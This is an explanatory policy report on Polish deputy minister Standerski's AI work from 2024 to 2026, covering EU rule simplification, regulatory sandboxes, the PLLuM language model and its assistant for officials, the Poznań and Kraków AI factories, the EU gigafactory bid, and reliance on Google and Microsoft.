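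By September 2026 the negotiations had stalled. At the Economic Forum in Karpacz, Standerski predicted that the result would be "cosmetic at most" (translated from Polish), naTemat's *Nie 50 nowych artykułów, a 50 mld euro* reported. He said that the EU was afraid of the word "deregulation" and that what it called simplification was neither simplification nor deregulation. He was speaking with Michał Kanownik, head of the technology trade association Cyfrowa Polska, in the association's zone at the forum. In June 2025 Standerski had been more protective of existing law, although he was then talking about the AI Act.

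He expected far more from a European digital wallet for businesses. A company would keep verified information about itself in an app, which would take data from public registers and file the required reports automatically. He said traditional bureaucracy would "simply disappear" (translated from Polish). The Polish presidency had already promoted the wallet in its June 2025 note and planned a workshop on it in Gdańsk.

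That forecast goes too far. A wallet can save a small company from sending its address and tax number to five offices, but it can't test a recruitment tool for bias or decide whether a person should review its rejections, which are the expensive parts of complying with the AI Act. The wallet also depends on writing common standards, the kind of work that delayed the AI Act. The ministry's own consultation summary says there will be no European Business Wallet without them.

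### Sandboxes shared with other countries

Standerski had more success with his proposal for cross-border sandboxes. The AI Omnibus provides for a European sandbox alongside the national ones. He said Poland had requested the European sandbox for many months, and the ministry counts it among the ideas the Commission took from Poland's presidency report. In his May interview, he said it could help if the EU set it up well, but Poland would not wait for it before opening its own. He promised firms access to computing power and relief from some paperwork.

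In August 2026, Poland was finalising a sandbox agreement with Czechia and Lithuania, according to Interia Biznes' *Dane medyczne. Resort cyfryzacji przygotowuje przepisy po wycieku danych*. A Polish company that wants to sell a hiring tool in all three countries might then face one test and one interpretation of the rules instead of three. The regulators would first have to agree on who supervises a test and whether Czechia and Lithuania accept the exceptions that Polish law lets the AI Commission approve.

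All three countries also signed a declaration in Prague on 3 September with six other states from the region. Týden.cz's *Devět zemí regionu se v Praze dohodlo na spolupráci v AI* (2026) reported that the nine agreed to coordinate their positions on EU AI policy and share experience, and that they planned an informal network of the officials responsible for AI. Even a successful joint sandbox would cover only three of the 27 national systems that worried Standerski in 2025.

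### Grok, deepfakes and false advertising

Standerski's statements about harm from AI mostly concern what people see online. In its 9 July 2025 letter to Virkkunen about Grok, the ministry also asked how the Commission's long-running case against X was progressing. The Digital Services Act was the practical choice for a complaint about Grok because it already gave the Commission power over very large platforms, while the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still weeks from taking effect.

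The members of parliament who raised the matter had also asked whether AI providers should need a representative in each country to receive people's claims, but Standerski didn't answer that in his reply of 7 September. To their questions about new deepfake rules and whether the ministry had studied Denmark's approach, he responded only by quoting the AI Act's requirement that anyone using AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. A label helps viewers who might otherwise believe a fake speech, but it does little for someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, a harm the new ban addresses directly. PISM describes the ban as a response to Grok, which had also produced pornographic images, including of children.

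He wrote to Virkkunen again in December 2025 about a wave of AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Poland to leave the EU. He said the scale "may suggest that we are dealing with an organised campaign" (Notes from Poland, *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit*, 2025). The government's spokesman, Adam Szłapka, said there was no doubt they were Russian disinformation. Standerski later announced that the Commission had asked the ministry for material on the videos, according to the Polish Press Agency.

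In November 2026, he pledged rules against online fraud and false advertising. Neither his 2025 interview with MLex nor his September 2025 letter on supervising AI models mentions the dangers of the most capable models or the possibility of people losing control of AI.

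## AI policy, Polish language models and computing investment, 2024 to 2026

The ministry's plan for developing AI in Poland is a policy running to 2030, which updates one from 2020. In April 2026 Standerski (2026) listed its five goals in a letter to the Sejm:

- a coordinated AI sector that supports the economy and public welfare
- a population with more than basic skills in using AI, backed by professional research
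- an efficient state that uses AI
- widespread use of AI in the main industries
- trustworthy AI that improves people's lives

The ministry hopes this will put Poland among the top 10 to 20 countries by 2030 in three rankings: the Tortoise Global AI Index, the Government AI Readiness Index and Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Standerski's letter doesn't give Poland's current place in any of them, which makes progress hard to judge. A ranking is also an awkward target because a country can improve and still fall if others improve faster.

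The share of companies that use AI is a better measure. The government wants to raise it from 8.7% in 2025 to 34% in 2030. In a January letter, Standerski (2026) cited an EU figure of 13.5% and called low adoption one of the biggest obstacles to AI in Poland.

The policy has moved slowly. The ministry consulted on it from 5 June to 1 July 2025, and in September Standerski told the Sejm that it had received about 1,000 proposed changes from nearly 200 people and organisations. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's April 2026 form for the cabinet resolution, *Uchwała Rady Ministrów w sprawie ustanowienia „Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji”*, names him as the official responsible.

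The AI policy was still a draft on 7 June 2026. AI Chamber, a business group, wanted a tax break for companies that adopt AI and a short plan that business owners could understand, according to Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI”* (2026). That month the cabinet adopted a broader digital strategy to 2035, as Interia Biznes' *Przyjęto nową strategię cyfryzacji państwa* reported, but not the AI policy. The draft, Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r*, leaves the resolution's number and date blank.

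Other measures depend on the delayed policy. Standerski wrote in April that the government would decide on spending after adopting it, that ministries would use their own resources, and that a timetable would follow within three months. A public list of the AI systems that government offices use also depends on the policy. When a member of the Sejm asked whether such a register existed, Standerski answered only that the policy provided for one.

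### PLLuM and the case for a Polish model

A consortium of Polish research institutions finished the first phase of PLLuM (Polish Large Language Model), the ministry's best-known AI project, on 31 December 2024. This phase produced 18 versions with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Larger versions usually give better answers but need more expensive hardware. In his January letter, Standerski put the budget at 33.5 million złoty (about €8 million), with 14.5 million for development in 2024 and 19 million for putting the models to use in 2025.

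PLLuM's cost was low partly because its developers built the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on Llama, an existing family of models from the American company Meta. Anyone can download PLLuM, but some versions are not licensed for commercial use.

Szymon Łukasik, who heads an AI safety research centre at NASK, said that the developers follow copyright law and the AI Act and get some of the data through contracts with its owners. Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników. „Musi być już precyzyjny”* (2026) reported that people write many of the practice questions and answers, which specialists then check.

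Standerski gave the Sejm several reasons for the state to pay for such a model. He wrote that PLLuM produces precise, clear Polish, which models made mainly for English do not. He also said its developers had protected it against producing harmful content, which matters in a public office. He gave no test results comparing it with other models, and the leading commercial models now write fluent Polish, so his claim about its Polish is hard to accept as it stands.

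His argument about control is stronger. In April he defined digital sovereignty as a wider choice of technology and, more importantly, the ability to create, control and maintain key systems even when outside supplies fail. Even if a commercial model writes better Polish, an office that runs PLLuM on Polish servers can keep its files there, and no foreign company can switch the model off.

### From city chatbots to an assistant for officials

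PLLuM has reached public offices, though sometimes later than planned or in different places.

| Use | Plan | Situation in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant in the mObywatel app | Finish the work by the end of 2025 | Running |
| City governments | Gdynia, Łódź and Częstochowa | Running in Gdynia, Łódź and Poznań |
| Assistant for officials | Announced by September 2025, without a date | On trial at the ministry since July |

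In a letter signed on 11 January 2026, Standerski still described the mObywatel assistant as due by the end of 2025. Gdynia uses PLLuM to answer residents' questions, and the town of Międzyzdroje uses it to extract data from documents. Nobody knows the full extent of its use, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without telling the developers.

Standerski and Łukasik presented the officials' assistant to journalists on 24 August 2026. The basic version answers questions, and the advanced version helps with legal work. Standerski gave the example of an official who asks whether Poland can register a same-sex marriage certificate issued abroad. The assistant would find the regulation that had taken effect the day before, add rulings by Polish and EU courts, and write a note with its sources.

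To test the assistant, staff entered a legal problem, received two or three answers and chose the one closest to the actual law. This helps developers improve the system, but it doesn't show how often the assistant is right, because the closest answer can still be wrong. The tests also revealed a fault in the tool for removing personal data from documents. It deleted every date, including the date an office had issued the document.

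NASK said in September that it had improved this tool, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie. Pierwsze moduły są już gotowe* (2026). It had finished two stages of testing and considered four functions ready: legal search, comparing documents, summarising them and removing personal data. The state's legal office, Prokuratoria Generalna, was to receive the assistant within weeks, and some local governments by the end of the year.

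The newspaper also asked what share of the legal assistant's answers were correct. NASK described its method but gave no figure. One of its measures, recall, is the share of relevant sources that a search finds. If a case depends on five provisions and the first ten results include four of them, recall is 80%. The fifth provision might still be the one that decides the case, so NASK grades the written answers separately.

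Standerski's safeguard is that the assistant makes no decisions and the official who signs a document remains responsible for it. This depends on how carefully officials check the assistant's work, and he said in August that the ministry would probably have to write guidelines for checking it. The guidelines are more urgent because a tool planned for the end of 2026 will draft routine letters for large numbers of similar cases. He favoured using AI in the courts to take minutes and remove personal data, but not to judge cases, and he expected progress to be slow until the courts were fully digital.

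### The AI factories in Poznań and Kraków

Polish researchers have had to ration the computing power needed to develop new versions of PLLuM. Standerski said that work on the next version had to be spread over several months of available machine time. Two AI factories, PIAST in Poznań and GAIA in Kraków, should ease the shortage. Both are at existing academic computing centres.

PIAST and GAIA together cost €170 million, split equally between Poland and the EU, according to Standerski's April letter. Radio Kraków's *Jest dotacja dla fabryki AI w Krakowie* puts GAIA's share at about €70 million, which leaves roughly €100 million for PIAST. Standerski has also cited 400 million złoty in public funds for PIAST, which is close to its whole cost and so probably includes the EU's half.

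In an August 2025 interview, XYZ.pl's *Poland's AI future*, Standerski said he expected the Poznań centre to be fully operational by the end of 2026. In April 2026 he told the Sejm that both factories would open in 2027. Ministry slides from July 2026, gov.pl's *Polska Gigafabryka AI* (2026), list the factories under "already operating today" (translated from Polish) on one page but describe them as under construction on another, which fits his timetable.

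The Poznań centre will focus on healthcare, factory automation and cybersecurity. Standerski wants companies to be able to apply remotely, without dozens of forms. A toy manufacturer, for example, could have a model adapted to its production line without buying the hardware.

Standerski also said in August 2025 that the ministry had secured more than 3 billion złoty for AI through 2027. Most of that was a 2.7-billion-złoty programme of loans for cloud and AI services at 0.5% interest. Use of the loans depends on demand from companies. Standerski was more worried about private investment than public money, saying that Poland ranked second to last in the EU for private investment.

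### The gigafactory bid

The AI gigafactory would be far larger than the two centres. Standerski compared it to Stargate, the American data-centre project, and said it could train dozens of models, including ones that work with satellite images or simulate biochemical processes.

On 20 June 2025, Poland sent the European Commission a preliminary bid to build a Baltic AI gigafactory with Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. The Commission received 76 bids and intended to support about six sites. Standerski thought that only around 15 would reach the final stage, and he agreed with his interviewer that Poland's chances were close to one in two, though six places for 15 projects would make them about 40%.

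A second call for partners that summer drew 275 applications, 148 from Poland. Universities and other organisations could apply as well as companies, although the interview's introduction describes the applicants as companies. Standerski sorted the applicants into seven groups and expected money from only four. He had not yet asked any of them how much they would pay, so the number of applications was better evidence of interest in using the gigafactory than of willingness to finance it.

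He was also discussing a joint project with Czechia, possibly with a second site there. If the Commission turned Poland down, he wanted to build a smaller gigafactory without EU funds, through a public-private partnership whose partners would receive computing time in proportion to their investment.

The EU changed the rules in January 2026. In an April letter, Standerski (2026) explained that it had dropped the contest for the best project and that national governments and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, would jointly buy computing services from private consortia. Poland could insist on a site in Poland but couldn't choose who would build it. Its own consortium, assembled over months, would have to compete with any other that wanted to build there.

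Bartłomiej Pejo, a member of the Sejm, had asked why the government had set no money aside when, in his view, the financial requirements had been known since April 2025. Standerski denied that the requirements had been known and said the first payment would be due in 2028 at the earliest. The January change largely supports him, because a 2025 budget request would have followed rules that the EU then replaced. He also said the ministry had formed a group of ten countries, including France and Germany, which asked the Commission for the tender documents and enough time to study them.

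The cabinet made its commitment on 14 July 2026. The ministry announced €100 million, but the resolution, *Uchwała nr 153 Rady Ministrów* (2026), allows up to €135.3 million between 2028 and 2033. VAT may explain part of the difference. The government may exchange up to €45 million of the commitment with other EU countries, so that each buys computing time in the other's gigafactory.

Poland wants one of four medium-sized projects, with a final capacity equal to at least 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The ministry's slides show how the public money would work:

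| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, in H100 chips | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Planned purchases of services | 2028–2033 | 2030–2035 |
| Guaranteed public purchases | €200 million | €800 million |
| National governments' half | €100 million | €400 million |

Poland's announced €100 million therefore covers the whole national share of the first phase. WBJ's *Poland fighting to build AI gigafactory with initial investment of €100 mln* reported that a further €400 million may follow, but the July resolution doesn't guarantee it.

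A private consortium has to pay the construction costs, which the ministry puts at about €3 billion, and bear the risk. None of this money is a building grant, but guaranteed sales make it easier for the consortium to borrow. Public purchases may not exceed 34% of the investment in computing equipment, so the consortium must find private customers for the rest.

"Now it is time for Polish companies to get involved" (translated from Polish), Standerski said in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026). The project thus depends on private investment, whose weakness had worried him a year earlier. The new model also gives little support to his promise to go ahead without the EU, because the resolution pays only for time in a gigafactory under the EU programme. A Polish project that lost the tender would need a different source of public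 money.

The EU opened the tender for seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Consortia would have 15 weeks to bid (Notes from Poland, *Poland enters race to host EU-backed AI gigafactory*, 2026), or until about 12 November. The EU planned to award contracts in early 2027, and the sites should open in 2028.

### Google, Microsoft and dependence on foreign technology

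In February 2025 Tusk appeared with executives from Google and Microsoft to announce the two American companies' plans for Poland. Google signed a memorandum with the Polish Development Fund, a state-owned investment group, and promised $5 million for training over five years. Microsoft said it would invest nearly 3 billion złoty, about 90 times PLLuM's budget.

These announcements differ from the state's own commitments in how firmly they bind anyone.

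| Plan | What stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AI factories, €170 million | Funding shared equally by Poland and the EU |
| Gigafactory services, up to €135.3 million | A cabinet resolution, but no payment without a working gigafactory |
| Gigafactory construction, about €3 billion | An estimate that depends on private investors |
| Google's memorandum | A statement of intent to cooperate |
| Google's training money and Microsoft's investment | Public promises by the companies |

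Tusk promoted the two deals, while Standerski said little about them. When XYZ asked in August 2025 whether he was tempted to make a deal with Google or Microsoft, he mentioned neither announcement. He said both companies had every right to their business model, but they design products to sell to as many customers as possible. His April 2026 letter on technological sovereignty doesn't name either company.

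He based his objection on Polish companies' experience with cloud computing. He said the share using it rose from around 25% to 50% in a single year, once cheap subscriptions became available. Most bought the same standard package as millions of others, and he doubted that it had made them more productive. He feared they would now wait for similar AI products and gain little from them.

He offered no figures on productivity, and his argument fits some firms better than others. A manufacturer with unusual machinery may well need its own model, but a three-person accounting office may be better off with a subscription than with a custom tool it has to maintain.

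Critics say the government has left Poland too dependent on foreign firms. A Polish cloud industry association commissioned a July 2026 report that makes this criticism. Polish cloud companies stand to gain if public offices buy less from Google and Microsoft, so the report's recommendations need independent support.

The government responds that Poland is building alternatives. In his April letter, Standerski cites PLLuM, open-source software, the AI factories, a government cloud and purchasing rules that favour Polish products. In September 2026 the finance minister, Andrzej Domański, said he wanted Poland to export AI services instead of importing them, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska regionalnym liderem w AI. Tak zapowiada minister* (2026).

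These projects reduce some kinds of dependence more than others. A copy of PLLuM on Polish servers would keep working if an American supplier cut off an office, even though parts of it are based on Meta's Llama. New computing centres are more exposed to foreign suppliers. According to Polskie Radio's *EU opens race for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ as Poland seeks a foothold* (2026), the EU presents the gigafactories as a way to rely less on foreign providers. But Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) points out that their chips will still be American. Standerski acknowledged the problem in April, writing that Europe needed its own semiconductors and that no country could achieve this alone.
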